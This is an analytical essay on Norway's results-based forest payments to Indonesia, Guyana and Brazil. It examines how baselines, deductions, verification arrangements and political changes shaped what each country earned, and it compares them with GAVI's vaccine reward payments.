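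In 2020 Norway agreed to pay for every eligible tonne, according to its Ministry of Climate and Environment's *Norway will pay 530 million NOK for reduced deforestation in Indonesia* (2020). In 2019 it had guaranteed payment only for "a portion" of the result, which it expected to be about 4.8 million tonnes, according to the ministry's *Indonesia reports reduced deforestation, triggering first carbon payment from Norway* (2019). The increase from 4.8 to 11.2 million tonnes was worth 32 million dollars. Part of it may reflect Norway's decision to pay for every eligible tonne, but Indonesia's own estimate probably changed too, since a news report reposted by APSN (2020) describes 4.8 million as the country's initial report. In 2021 Indonesia ended the agreement because it had not received the agreed money, as Energy Connects' *Indonesia ends deforestation deal with Norway, citing non-payment*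 reported.

According to the APSN report, Indonesia's minister said the World Bank had set the price of 5 dollars for REDD+. *Indonesia Reduces Deforestation, Norway to Pay Up* traces the price to earlier deals with other countries. Its publisher, the World Resources Institute, is a research organisation that receives Norwegian money for its forest work. The price wasn't based on any estimate of what limiting deforestation costs Indonesia.

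Results then grew much faster than payments. AENOR's *Indonesia* (2023) verified 49.1 million payable tonnes for 2017/18 and 136.4 million for 2018/19, and AENOR's *Indonesia* (2024) verified 133.1 million for 2019/20. With the first year's result, these come to 330 million tonnes, worth 1.65 billion dollars at the old price, which is more than Norway had promised for the whole partnership. The formula stopped setting the payment once the result was too large for Norway to afford, and by Indonesia's account Norway has paid 216 million.

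### What the deductions guard against

The partnership's *Detailed steps for calculating results based payments under the Indonesia-Norway forest partnership* (2020) splits the 35 percent deduction into 20 percent for uncertainty in the estimates and 15 percent for Indonesia's own ambition, meaning reductions that it should make without being paid. Indonesia can't sell the deducted tonnes to anyone else.

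The partners deduct nothing for leakage, when clearing moves elsewhere, because the accounts cover the whole country, although they miss clearing that moves abroad. Their rules also mention the risk of reversal, when a forest that survives this year burns or is cleared later, but set no separate percentage for it, so the general deduction has to cover it. The payer doesn't get its money back if the forest burns five years later.

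The 20 percent deduction applies to the reduction, which is a small difference between two large estimates. For 2016/17 the deduction comes to 3.5 million tonnes. If the baseline was 1.3 percent too high, the error was larger than the deduction. If actual emissions were 10 percent higher than reported, there was no reduction. Brazil's 2010 result was much less sensitive to error, because 10 percent more clearing would have lowered it by only 5.5 percent. A flat percentage therefore protects the payer least when the result is small, which is when an error matters most.

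The measured result depends heavily on the choice of satellite data. WRI reports that Global Forest Watch, a public mapping service, recorded a 60 percent fall in Indonesia's loss of undisturbed forest between 2016 and 2017. In the official figures behind the payment, clearing fell by 18 percent between 2015/16 and 2016/17. The two records cover different forests and different months, so both could be right. AENOR found the official maps at least 85 percent accurate at telling types of land apart, but Indonesia had not yet tested how accurately they showed year-to-year change, which is what Norway was paying for.

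A further deduction prevents two payers from rewarding the same tonnes. For 2019/20, it removed 33 million tonnes that other schemes might also claim, reducing the total from 237.6 million to 204.7 million before the 35 percent deduction.

### Who checks the figures, and who chooses them

| Check | Who does it | Who appoints them | What they check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | A technical committee of six experts | Brazil's environment ministry | The ministry's own method for the cleared area, and its carbon estimate |
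| Guyana | The Norwegian company Det Norske Veritas (DNV) | Norway and Guyana jointly, under their agreement | The Guyana Forestry Commission's figures |
| Indonesia | AENOR | Norway's environment ministry, under terms agreed with Indonesia | Whether Indonesia followed the agreed method |
| United Nations | Experts from a list that governments nominate | The UN climate secretariat | The reference level and the reported results |

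Brazil's arrangement is the least independent. The ministry calculates the result, then appoints the people who attest it, after consulting a national climate forum. Coppe/UFRJ's *Coppe Director appointed as member of the Amazon Fund Technical Committee* (2024) records that the minister, Marina Silva, chose the head of a Rio de Janeiro research institute as one of the six members. MMA's *Registro de Reuniao*, the minutes of a meeting at the ministry, notes that the ministry also runs the committee's work. The members are respected scientists who serve unpaid, and outsiders can compare INPE's figures with other satellite records. Still, Norway was relying on Brazil's own measurement of the result it was paying for. Riksrevisjonen, Norway's state auditor, criticised the Norwegian ministry's forest spending on this point, concluding that verification was only partly in place and that progress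 had been slow "also in Brazil".

Indonesia and Norway wrote stricter rules. The protocol of the Indonesia-Norway partnership (2020) requires an open tender and bars from the verification team nationals of either country and experts whom either government has nominated to the UN list. The nationality rule would have kept DNV's Norwegian staff off a team in Guyana. Indonesia may comment on a draft, and the verifiers must respond in writing. AENOR might be strict because its client, Norway, is the payer and benefits from a low figure, but Norway also wanted a success to show its voters after ten years without a payment for Indonesia's results.

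What the verifiers check matters more than who appoints them. AENOR recalculated every figure in Indonesia's spreadsheet and compared the maps with the reported areas. But it did not test the carbon figures in depth, because both governments had already agreed to take them from the reference level that Indonesia submitted to the United Nations. UN experts examine that reference level in a technical exchange, but they cannot reject it. A mistake in the reference level can therefore survive both checks.

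AENOR's report on 2019/20 shows the limits of such a check. Indonesia reported emissions of 40.3 million tonnes, 85 percent below the baseline. AENOR warned that the ministry's way of interpreting images might understate clearing that year and overstate it in the baseline years. Either error would increase the payment. AENOR then confirmed that the result was free of material error under the agreed rules, and listed its concerns as recommendations. It interviewed officials remotely that year instead of visiting, on the grounds that its team had been there the year before.

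### When recipients' own figures set the payment

GAVI, an alliance that funds vaccines in poorer countries, paid governments 20 dollars for each additional child who received a third dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The governments counted the children themselves and had to pass an audit of their data before they were paid.

In December 2008 Stephen Lim and colleagues at the University of Washington published a study in *The Lancet* that compared official immunization reports with independent surveys across 193 countries from 1986 to 2006. According to the university's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008), officially reported coverage rose by 9 percent after GAVI's launch in 1999, but the surveys showed a rise of only 4.9 percent. In the countries that GAVI was paying, governments reported 13.9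 million additional immunized children, while the surveys supported about 7.4 million. GAVI had paid 290 million dollars, but at 20 dollars a child it should have paid about 150 million, with a range of 115 to 184 million.

elEconomista reported that two-thirds of the countries studied over-reported, with particularly large gaps in Pakistan and five African countries, including Mali and Liberia. Lim said his team didn't know exactly why the figures diverged, and that some countries had under-reported. Poor records could explain part of the gap without any dishonesty. But the overpayment was large, and in a passage quoted in TechNet-21's *Accuracy of Immunization Coverage Data*, Lim and colleagues warned that a reason to over-report "will always exist with performance-based payments". They recommended independent monitoring and better measurement. GAVI froze its reward payments within days,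 according to Development Today's *GAVI halts reward payments. Study reveals bogus vaccine reporting* (2008).

Forest payments are less exposed to this in one respect, because anyone with satellite images can look for missing trees, while checking vaccinations means going from house to house. But it is harder for outsiders to challenge the carbon estimates and the interpretation of the images.

The incentive to exaggerate also depends on whether the next unit earns anything. Each additional child in a GAVI report was worth 20 dollars. Brazil already had over ten times as many tonnes as Norway would buy, so it had little to gain by inflating its figures or by saving another thousand square kilometres of forest. Indonesia's incentive in 2016/17 was closer to that of a country reporting to GAVI, because Norway had agreed to buy every eligible tonne. Each additional tonne of reported reduction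 was worth 3.25 dollars after the deduction.

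## Who sets the baseline, and how much does it decide?

The forest formula starts by subtracting the actual clearing from a baseline, which is an estimate of the clearing that would have happened if the country had carried on as before. Satellites can measure the actual clearing, but no later measurement can show that the baseline was right, because it describes events that didn't take place. The two sides can only ask whether it was a reasonable estimate when they made it.

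The baseline determines how much the recipient earns in total, but usually not what it earns by sparing one more hectare. In 2009 Norway and Guyana agreed to count a hectare as 367 tonnes of carbon dioxide at 5 dollars a tonne, so every hectare that Guyana left standing raised its maximum payment by 1,835 dollars. A higher baseline doesn't change that amount. It adds a fixed sum, which the recipient gets without doing anything new. But if the baseline is lower than what the country is going to clear anyway, the payment is zero, and sparing one more hectare earns nothing.

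A baseline that is too high wastes the payer's money, and one that is too low removes the recipient's incentive. A payer with a fixed budget can face both problems at once, as Norway may have when Brazil's baseline yielded far more tonnes of emission reductions than Norway could buy.

The simplest baseline is a country's average past clearing, on the assumption that the next few years will look like the last ten. This suits a country that has cleared a lot and could clear less, but one that never cleared much can earn almost nothing. Negotiators sometimes raise the average for such countries, for example by mixing in the higher clearing rates of others. Alternatively, the parties can fix a ceiling, and the recipient gets paid as long as clearing stays below it. A ceiling is easier to defend because it doesn't require an estimate of what would have happened without the payments, but it also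 doesn't show how much clearing the payments prevented. Brazil used a past average. Guyana and Norway started with a raised average and later added a ceiling.

### What Guyana could earn under different baselines

In 2009 nobody had reliable figures for forest clearing in Guyana. The *Joint Concept Note on REDD+ cooperation between Guyana and Norway* (2009) put the national rate at 0.3 percent of the forest a year, based on estimates ranging from 0.1 to 0.4 percent. It set the baseline at 0.45 percent, halfway between that rate and the 0.6 percent it gave for tropical countries that were losing forest.

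The two governments illustrated the formula with a year in which Guyana cleared 0.3 percent of its 15 million hectares of forest. This was 22,500 hectares less than the baseline, equivalent to 8.26 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, for a maximum payment of 41.3 million dollars. Guyana could therefore have earned that amount by clearing forest at exactly the rate both governments believed to be normal.

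The normal rate turned out to be far lower. The consultancy Pöyry studied satellite images and other data, and found that Guyana had lost about 0.02 percent of its forest a year between 1990 and 2009. In the first year of the agreement the rate was 0.056 percent, nearly three times as high. With the 2009 note's own figures for forest area, carbon and price, the maximum payments are:

| Baseline | If Guyana clears 0.056% | If Guyana clears nothing |
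|---|---|---|
| 0.45% (2009) | $108.4 million | $123.9 million |
| 0.275% (2011) | $60.3 million | $75.7 million |
| 0.02% (past rate) | Nothing | $5.5 million |

Each row describes the same forest, and in the middle column Guyana also behaves the same way in every row. It earns 108 million dollars or nothing depending on the baseline. With the past rate as the baseline, it would have cleared 5,400 hectares more than allowed.

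These differences did not affect how much Guyana received, because Norway's budget limited the payments. Norway had promised at most about 50 million dollars a year, and the two governments wrote in 2009 that Norwegian support was unlikely ever to reach the formula's maximum. Norway paid 30 million dollars in 2010 and 40 million in 2011. Both sums were below the maximum even with the baseline at 0.275 percent, so Guyana's payments did not fall when the governments cut the baseline by almost 40 percent.

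### The 2011 ceiling

Global Witness, a campaign group, called the 0.45 percent level unrealistically high and demanded a new one based on historical data. It calculated that clearing could rise twentyfold without exceeding the limit. Guyana and Norway had partly foreseen this problem, agreeing in 2009 that payments from 2011 would also depend on clearing staying below a level "as close to historical levels as is reasonable", once they knew what those levels were.

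The 0.275 percent baseline still averaged Guyana's deforestation rate with that of other tropical countries. If Guyana's rate was 0.02 percent, the other rate must have been about 0.53 percent, so nearly all of Guyana's baseline came from clearing elsewhere. In their revised note, quoted by Kaieteur News (2011), the governments acknowledged that with such a baseline alone, Guyana could collect "significant payments" while its clearing rose towards 0.275 percent.

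They therefore added a ceiling. According to Stabroek News' *Stricter deforestation limits set in revised Norway deal*, Norway would reduce the payment once clearing passed 0.056 percent and pay nothing at 0.1 percent. Per Fredrik Pharo, deputy director of Norway's forest initiative, said that clearing below 0.056 percent was so low by world standards that "it really doesn't matter", and that such small areas were close to the limit of what anyone could measure.

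The ceiling changed Guyana's incentives much more than the new baseline did. Without the ceiling, a rise in clearing from 0.056 to 0.1 percent would have lowered the maximum payment from 60 to 48 million dollars. With it, those extra 6,600 hectares would have cost Guyana the whole 60 million, or about 25 dollars for each tonne emitted instead of 5. Measured against the 40 million dollars that Norway actually paid in 2011, the loss would still have been more than 16 dollars a tonne. Above 0.1 percent the incentive disappears, because the government has already lost the year's payment and would lose no more of it by allowing further mining.

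The governments' choice of ceiling is harder to defend. The threshold of 0.056 percent was Guyana's deforestation rate in the first year of the deal. If the governments had used the average from before the deal, the payment would already have been shrinking. They also exempted a hydropower plant at Amaila Falls from the ceiling, although its construction would clear up to 4,500 hectares. The formula would still have cut Guyana's payment by about 8 million dollars for those hectares. The governments argued that the plant would remove over 92 percent of the country's energy emissions. Laura Furones of Global Witness asked what a maximum was for "if not everyone needs to play by the rules".

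### Was success guaranteed?

Hook and Laing, in *The politics and performativity of REDD+ reference levels* (2022), argue that the baseline was meant to make the programme look successful. With a baseline of 0.275 percent and a past rate of 0.02 percent, success was "all but guaranteed", even if people in Guyana went on using the forest as before. A high baseline also suited Norway, the payer, because it could claim credit for more avoided emissions. Hook and Laing add that Norway paid out the whole remaining balance in 2019, although Guyana had exceeded 0.056 percent in several years.

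The critics are right about the baseline, which was far above every recorded deforestation rate. The Government of Guyana's *Guyana's Revised Forest Reference Level 2023* (2024) gives a range of 0.02 to 0.079 percent for 2009 to 2022. The criticism applies less well to the ceiling. In the worst year, Guyana was 0.021 percentage points below the rate at which it would have lost all payment, or about 3,000 hectares on the 2009 forest area. A few new mining districts could clear that much.

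Their point about the final payment also needs qualifying, because exceeding 0.056 percent was supposed to reduce a payment, not cancel it. Norway ended up paying about 91 percent of its maximum in kroner, so any deductions can't have been large overall. In its *Explanatory Note 1* for the UN, the Government of Guyana acknowledges that some elements of the payments were not based on performance, which makes it harder to tell from the totals how strictly Norway applied the scale.

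### The case for paying countries that cleared little

On the figures above, a strictly historical baseline would have offered Guyana at most 5.5 million dollars a year, and only if it stopped all clearing, including for gold mining. Brazil, which had cleared vast areas, could claim results worth billions. A rule that offers large payments to countries that cleared heavily in the past and little to those that didn't seems unfair. It may also be unwise, because miners and planters can move to a country that isn't being paid.

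*Writing the Rules for a New REDD Paradigm* (Forest Trends, 2011) reports Norway's defence that the money was meant to prevent a future rise in clearing, not to reduce a rate that was already low. On that view, Guyana's low rate of clearing before 2009 is weak evidence of how roads and high gold prices would have affected it afterwards.

The averaging rule of 2009 also had a better rationale than its critics acknowledged. Suppose two countries have equal areas of forest, and one clears 1 percent a year while the other clears 0.2 percent. The average is 0.6 percent. If each country's baseline lies halfway between its own rate and the average, the baselines are 0.8 and 0.4 percent. The country that cleared little has room to earn, while the country that cleared a lot must improve before it earns anything. Because the baselines add up to the same total as the actual rates, payers as a group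 don't reward a reduction that never happened. The governments said their method would have this property if all forest countries used it.

Only Guyana used the tropical deforestation rate in setting its baseline. Brazil and Indonesia used their own past averages, so no country accepted a lower baseline to offset Guyana's higher one. The tropical rate of 0.6 percent also left out countries whose forests weren't shrinking, so the combined baselines would have been too high even if every country had used it.

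Without the agreement, clearing in Guyana would have had to rise to nearly fourteen times its average over the previous two decades to reach 0.275 percent. Mining caused 85 percent of clearing between 2001 and 2012, and the rate reached 0.079 percent in 2012, when the gold price peaked. The agreement was already in force that year, so the rate might have been higher without it, but estimating how much higher requires evidence on the payments' effect. A baseline that followed the gold price would probably have been more accurate, though Guyana could not then have known in advance how much it would be paid for a given amount of clearing. Paying a flat sum for each standing hectare would remove the need for a baseline, but most of the money would go to forest that nobody threatens.

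### Brazil's moving average

Brazil's government designed the Amazon Fund's rule itself in 2008, and Norway accepted it "without modifications", according to Norway's Ministry of Climate and Environment in *Norway is committed to the partnership with Brazil on reducing deforestation* (2017). The baseline is the average clearing over ten years, and it moves forward every five years. Brazil's success therefore lowered its own baseline. The last two rows of this table apply the same rule to INPE's annual figures, including its estimate for 2025:

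| Results for | Years averaged | Baseline (km²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | 1996–2005 | 19,625 |
| 2011–2015 | 2001–2010 | 16,531 |
| 2016–2020 | 2006–2015 | 8,141 |
| 2021–2025 | 2011–2020 | about 7,150 |
| 2026–2030 | 2016–2025 | about 8,940 |

For years the rule had no visible effect, because Brazil's reductions were worth far more than Norway had budgeted to pay. That changed with the 2016 results. The preliminary figure for clearing was 7,989 km², only 152 km² below the new baseline, and the Norwegian ministry calculated that it could pay at most about $35 million, compared with the roughly $110 million a year it had been paying. The rise in clearing limited the payment only because the baseline had changed. Under the previous baseline, the same clearing would have counted as a reduction of 8,542 km², worth $2.1 billion at the fund's price and carbon estimate.

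Because the margin was so small, the payment also depended heavily on the measurement. If the final figure had been 2 percent higher than the preliminary one, Norway could have paid nothing, and INPE later corrected its 2024 figure by more than that. In this case INPE revised the figure down to 7,893 km², which raised the maximum payment to about 60 million dollars.

Less obviously, the rule lets a country that clears more recover its lost results later through higher baselines. Each year falls into two successive ten-year periods, and each period sets the baseline for five years of results. An extra square kilometre of clearing therefore raises ten later baselines by a tenth of a square kilometre each. The country eventually recovers the full square kilometre of result it lost, so it is worse off only because it has to wait. With a discount factor of 0.9, it recovers 38 to 59 percent of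 the loss in present value, depending on how soon the next reset comes. A price of 5 dollars a tonne then provides an incentive of only 2 to 3 dollars a tonne.

That calculation assumes that the payer buys every tonne and that clearing stays below the baseline. Norway bought far fewer, so it is unlikely that anyone in Brasília cleared forest to raise a baseline. But high clearing raises the next baseline whatever the intention. Between 2019 and 2022 Brazil cleared 45,600 km², about 11,400 a year. If clearing in those four years had matched the average of the other six in the 2016–2025 period, the next baseline would be about 7,290 km² instead of 8,940. The difference would raise Brazil's result by some 80 million tonnes a year until 2030, worth 400 million dollars a year. Brazil's current government, which reduced clearing, could therefore receive larger donations because the previous government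 let clearing rise.

The fund may no longer work this way, because the ten-year rule can't produce the 1.2 billion tonnes that BNDES reports for the years since 2023. Under that rule, Brazil would have had no result for 2023, when clearing was about 9,060 km². If the 41.8 percent fall that iG reported for 2026 holds, the four years together would yield about 370 million tonnes, less than a third of the bank's figure. BNDES must have used some other comparison. In its annual report for 2025, the Amazon Fund compares clearing with the year before. Brazil's environment ministry may still use the ten-year average to set the limit on donations, but a payer can't tell from the published total.

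Brazil already had a second official baseline. CONAREDD+, the national commission that divides the country's forest results among its states, used the 1996–2015 average when it assessed 2018 in its *Resolução 11/2022* (2022). Clearing averaged 19,625 km² a year in 1996–2005 and 8,141 km² in 2006–2015, or about 13,900 km² a year over the full twenty years. Clearing in 2018 was about 7,540 km², which is about 600 km² below the ten-year average for 2006–2015 and more than 6,300 km² below the twenty-year average. The choice of baseline therefore changed the reduction about tenfold, although the amount of clearing was not in dispute.

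### From Norway's payments to carbon credits

Norway paid Guyana for results up to 2015, and Guyana then looked for other buyers. It had already submitted a new baseline to the United Nations in 2014, again by averaging its own rate, this time for 2001 to 2012, with the rate for the tropics as a whole. UN experts assessed this baseline, 46.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, in 2015. The UNFCCC's table of results shows Guyana's emissions 31 to 37 million tonnes below it in every year from 2013 to 2022, so actual emissions averaged about 11 million tonnes a year, a quarter of the baseline.

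The credits come from the Architecture for REDD+ Transactions (ART), which issues carbon credits to whole countries and provinces under a standard called TREES. The standard lets countries with much forest and little clearing add an allowance for the carbon in their standing forest to their past emissions. A verification company, Aster Global, confirmed that Guyana's figures for 2016 to 2020, and then for 2021, met the standard. In December 2022 Guyana's president announced that the oil company Hess would pay 750 million dollars for 37.5 million credits, according to REDD-Monitor's *Crooked Carbon Business*. That is 20 dollars a tonne, four times Norway's price.

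An inflated baseline does more harm in such a sale. If Norway paid for a tonne that Guyana would never have emitted, Norway lost 5 dollars and the atmosphere was no worse off. If a company buys a credit for the same tonne and uses it to cancel out a tonne of its own, the company's emissions are not offset by any real reduction. Hook and Laing raised this danger for offsetting in general. Rainforest Foundation UK (2023) points out that the oil industry would now be financing Guyana's low-carbon strategy, which allows the country to keep producing its own oil. Vice-president Bharrat Jagdeo sees no conflict, since Guyana has to pay for its climate policy somehow.

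### The 2025 assessment

In December 2024 Guyana proposed a new baseline of 141.9 million tonnes a year, three times the old one. Two UN experts examined it in March 2025, and Guyana submitted a corrected version in June. UNFCCC's *Report on the technical assessment of the proposed forest reference level* (2025) records the changes, in millions of tonnes a year:

| Component | Original proposal | Revised |
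|---|---|---|
| Average emissions, 2018–2022 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| Allowance of 0.1% of the carbon in the forest | 21.7 | 21.7 |
| Carbon dioxide that the forest absorbs | 106.5, added to emissions | 68.1, listed separately as a removal |
| Emissions baseline | 141.9 | 32.7 |

Most of the fall in the baseline came from correcting a sign error. Guyana had added the carbon dioxide absorbed by growing trees to its emissions instead of subtracting it. If officials had counted only emissions against the original baseline, an average year would have shown a reduction of 128 million tonnes. Guyana had also estimated growth from a study of unlogged plots without subtracting the trees that die, which more than doubled the growth rate there, and it had assumed that cleared soil releases all its carbon at once instead of over twenty years.

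Carbon Pulse's *Revised Guyana forest baselines show lower emissions, less removals after UN assessment* (2025) correctly described this as a sharp cut to the headline figures. But the experts did not change the allowance of 21.7 million tonnes, which now makes up two-thirds of the emissions baseline. Guyana justified the allowance with population growth, new roads, timber and gold prices, and the clearing in 2012. The experts asked for more justification and commended the detail Guyana added. It was not their job to decide whether emissions would really have tripled, and they could not have rejected the figure if they doubted it.

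If Guyana's emissions stay at their 2018-2022 level, it will record a reduction of 21.7 million tonnes every year against the UN baseline. At Norway's old price, that is worth 108 million dollars a year, which by coincidence is about what the 0.45 percent baseline would have produced in 2010. At the price Hess agreed to pay, it is worth 433 million. No buyer has to accept the UN baseline, and ART applies its own rules, but the figure is already used elsewhere.

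Results depend on which emissions are counted as well as on the allowance. In the results Guyana reported against the old baseline, 2019 had the lowest emissions of the decade, at about 9 million tonnes. In the December 2024 proposal, 2019 had the highest emissions of the five years, at 17.2 million. The reversal is probably because the newer accounts include fires, shifting cultivation, soil and other items that the older ones left out. UN analysts who reviewed the older results in July 2025 found them "mostly consistent" with the data behind the old baseline (UNFCCC 2025). Such a review can establish that a country counted emissions the same way in its results and its baseline, but not that the baseline was a good guess.

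In July 2026 Guyana pledged to cut forest emissions by 32.7 million tonnes a year by 2030 if it receives carbon finance, according to Carbon Pulse's *Guyana pledges 32.7 MtCO2e annual emissions cut in UN targets* (2026). The promised cut equals the new emissions baseline and is about three times what Guyana's forests emitted each year between 2018 and 2022, so even if Guyana ended all clearing and logging, about two-thirds of the cut would be to emissions that nobody has ever measured.

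## What happened to Norway's payments when Brazil changed course?

Norway stopped its payments to Brazil in 2019 because Brazil's new government had abolished the committees that ran the Amazon Fund. The two countries were not disputing the baseline or the price. Brazil had cleared less forest than its baseline in the year to July 2018, so it had a result to be paid for.

### Who controls the Amazon Fund

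The state development bank, BNDES, holds the donations, assesses projects and pays for them. A guidance committee, COFA, decides what kinds of project the fund may support. The federal government, the Amazon states and civil society each have one vote on it, and a decision needs all three votes, so federal ministers can't redirect the money alone. A separate technical committee, CTFA, certifies how many tonnes of emissions Brazil avoided.

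Donors have no vote, so they can influence the Amazon Fund only through their contracts with BNDES and by deciding whether to give more. This suited both governments in 2008. Brazil kept foreigners out of decisions about the Amazon, and Norway could tell its voters that no single Brazilian ministry controlled the money.

Paying in arrears protects Norway only until it hands over the money. A donation can then stay at BNDES for years before a project uses it, and during that time Norway depends on Brazil to keep the fund working as agreed.

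### The break of 2019

In December 2018 Norway announced a payment of 600 million kroner (70 million dollars) for Brazil's results in 2017, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Climate and Environment's *Norway to pay USD 70 million to Brazil* (2018). The Norwegian government reported that the minister, Ola Elvestuen, promised to support the fund until 2020 and looked forward to talks with the incoming administration. Jair Bolsonaro, who had campaigned against environmental fines and new indigenous reserves, became president of Brazil on 1 January 2019.

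In April Bolsonaro signed a decree that abolished many federal councils and committees from the end of June, unless the government acted to keep them. It did not keep COFA or CTFA.

In May his environment minister, Ricardo Salles, said that a review of the fund's contracts with non-governmental organisations had found irregularities. He wanted to give the federal government a larger share of the seats on COFA and to use the fund to compensate landowners with property inside protected areas. Norway and Germany opposed the changes. Brazil's federal audit court had earlier found that the fund was generally spending its money properly. Spring wrote in *COP28*, a 2023 Reuters report, that the alleged irregularities were unspecified and that the government had provided no evidence for them.

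Bolsonaro also argued that foreign governments were using the Amazon to interfere in Brazilian affairs. He had a point, since a donor that stops paying because of who sits on a Brazilian committee is trying to influence how Brazil governs itself. But Brazil had designed the committee, and the donors had given their money on the understanding that it would exist. Salles could have proposed new rules and left the old committees in place until the donors agreed.

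In early August Bolsonaro dismissed the director of INPE, the space institute that measures deforestation, after accusing it of publishing false figures showing a rise. Norway based its payments on INPE's measurements, so the dismissal also threatened the evidence for future payments.

On 16 August Norway announced that the abolition of the committees had left it with "no legal and technical basis" for that year's contribution (Ministry of Climate and Environment, *Norway's contribution to the Amazon Fund for 2019*, 2019). The technical part was true, because without CTFA nobody could certify Brazil's result. The ministry did not accuse Brazil of anything in the announcement and said talks were continuing. But according to Estado de Minas, Norway said in 2019 that Brazil had failed to keep the agreement, and NICFI's *The Amazon Fund is re-activated* later called the abolition a breach of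 the original terms.

Germany had provided about 6 percent of the fund's money. Six days before Norway's announcement, Germany's environment minister, Svenja Schulze, suspended about 35 million euros for other forest projects in Brazil because clearing was rising. Norway, by contrast, withheld money over the rules for certifying and spending. Bolsonaro suggested that Norway send its money to the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, to replant forests in Germany.

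### What the halt cost Brazil

Estado de Minas reported that the payment Norway suspended was about 133 million reais, or roughly 33 million dollars at the time. Bolsonaro's decree froze about 3 billion reais that the fund already held but had not committed to projects, because the fund could not approve new projects without COFA. Projects that already had contracts continued.

According to a chart by the Brazilian government (2026), the fund approved an average of about 300 million reais of projects a year between 2009 and 2018, after adjusting for inflation. It approved none from 2019 to 2022. At the earlier rate, it would have approved about 1.2 billion reais of new projects in those four years, around nine times what Norway withheld. Much of this spending was delayed rather than lost, because the money stayed in BNDES and the next government could spend it.

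That delay hurt state fire brigades, indigenous organisations and environmental groups most. Federal agencies lost out too. Infobae's *La deforestación en la Amazonía de Brasil cayó* (2026) reported that the fund approved 825.7 million reais for environmental enforcement after the restart. But a government that was already cutting those agencies would not have missed that money much. It couldn't use the fund for roads or pensions, and it objected to many of the organisations that received grants.

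The suspension cost Brazil only one annual payment, because clearing stayed above the baseline from 2019 to 2022. Norway would have owed nothing for those years even if Brazil had kept the committees.

The frozen money was partly like money in escrow. The government couldn't spend it freely, Norway didn't take it back, and it became available again once a Brazilian government restored the agreed conditions. But BNDES is a Brazilian state bank whose president Bolsonaro appointed, so it wasn't an independent third party. The money stayed intact because the fund's contracts and rules limited its use, and perhaps also because nobody in the government wanted it enough to challenge them.

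### Why withholding did not stop the clearing

By the time Norway acted, the forest year to July 2019 had ended and clearing had already jumped to about 10,100 km², so Norway could only hope to reverse the rise. Before it could earn anything again, Brazil would have had to restore the committees and cut clearing by nearly 2,000 km² a year to get back to its baseline, a reduction Norway did not pay for. Cuts below the baseline might then have earned it a sum like the 33 million dollars it had just lost.

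Bolsonaro's government saw enforcing limits on forest clearing as a burden on farmers and miners, and Norway's payment was too small to make up for that burden. The same payment had been enough for earlier governments, which probably wanted to limit clearing anyway.

Norway also paid nothing to the ranchers and land speculators who cleared the forest. They responded to the risk of a fine or the loss of a loan. Infobae reports that between 2019 and 2022 environmental agencies suffered cuts, applied fewer sanctions and stopped issuing fines based on satellite images. The government also dropped the federal plan against Amazon deforestation in 2020, according to Veja's *Desmatamento cai ao menor nível desde 1988 na Amazônia e no Cerrado*. Clearing rose by about 60 percent under Bolsonaro.

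His successor's government did the reverse. From 2023 to 2026 Brazil's environmental agency, Ibama, carried out 76,095 inspections, imposed 11.8 billion reais in fines and barred the use of 18,630 km² of land. Brazil collects only a small part of such fines, but the total imposed was nearly 90 times the payment Norway withheld in 2019, and the fines were imposed on the people clearing the land.

Bolsonaro responded faster to a threat to trade. On 23 August 2019, as fires in the Amazon made news around the world, France said it would oppose a trade agreement between the European Union and Mercosur, a South American trade bloc. Bolsonaro authorised the army to fight the fires the same day. Public anger at home may have mattered as much as France's threat, and clearing rose again the following year despite the army. Still, losing the trade agreement would have hurt the farmers who supported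 him, whereas losing the Amazon Fund hurt mainly his opponents.

### The Supreme Court and the restart

In June 2020 four opposition parties asked Brazil's Supreme Court to rule that the government was neglecting its constitutional duty to protect the environment by leaving the fund idle. On 3 November 2022 the court agreed, by ten votes to one, and gave the federal government 60 days to reactivate the fund. Bolsonaro had lost the presidential election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva four days earlier.

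No court could have made Norway pay or made Brazil keep its promise to Norway. But Brazilian political parties could sue their own government under the constitution, and they obtained an order that served Norway's purpose. The order took more than two years and came too late to show whether Bolsonaro would have obeyed it. It may matter more in future, as a precedent against any president who again wants to shut the fund by decree.

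On 1 January 2023, his first day in office, Lula signed decrees that restored COFA and revived the anti-deforestation plans. NICFI reported that Norway's climate minister, Espen Barth Eide, had confirmed to his Brazilian counterpart, Marina Silva, that the fund could again spend its money on new projects. Brazil therefore had about 3 billion reais to spend before it had reduced clearing or received any new donation. According to the Brazilian government's chart, inflation-adjusted approvals were 608 million reais in 2023, 1,005 million in 2024 and 2,226 million in 2025.

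Other donors, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and the European Union, had pledged 4 billion reais by December 2023, according to Spring. Much of that hasn't reached the fund. Norway alone had given about 3 billion reais before the freeze, and iG puts all donations since 2008 at 5.64 billion, including Norway's latest, so at most about 2.6 billion can have arrived since the restart. The United States had promised 500 million dollars but delivered only a small part before Donald Trump returned to office, so a change of government can also lead a payer to break its promise.

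### Which results Norway paid for after 2023

Norway announced 50 million dollars for the fund in December 2023. Spring and NICFI both link the payment to a fall in clearing of about 50 percent between January and November of that year. INPE's annual survey, PRODES, can't produce a figure for that period because it covers the last seven months of one forest year and the first four of the next. The 50 percent probably came from DETER, INPE's rapid alert system, which is meant to help inspectors catch illegal loggers at work.

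For the forest year to July 2023, PRODES recorded a fall in deforestation of only about 22 percent, and Brazil had no reduction to be paid for under the ten-year baseline. So Norway paid for a change of direction, measured on provisional data, rather than a reduction under the fund's original rule. This made political sense because the new government had done what Norway wanted, but it makes the money look more like a grant to a friendly government than payment for a measured result.

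The next payment is easier to match. In November 2024 Norway announced 670 million kroner, or 60 million dollars according to NICFI's *Norway to provide USD 60 million to Brazil following reduction in deforestation* (2024), for a 31 percent reduction in deforestation from the previous year. INPE's first estimate for the year to July 2024 implies the same reduction. The Norwegian Office of the Prime Minister gave the period as August 2023 to June 2024, which is a month short and probably a slip, and called the rate the fifth lowest since 1988. INPE (2025) published the final figure eight months later, which lowered the reduction to 28 percent and made the year the sixth lowest.

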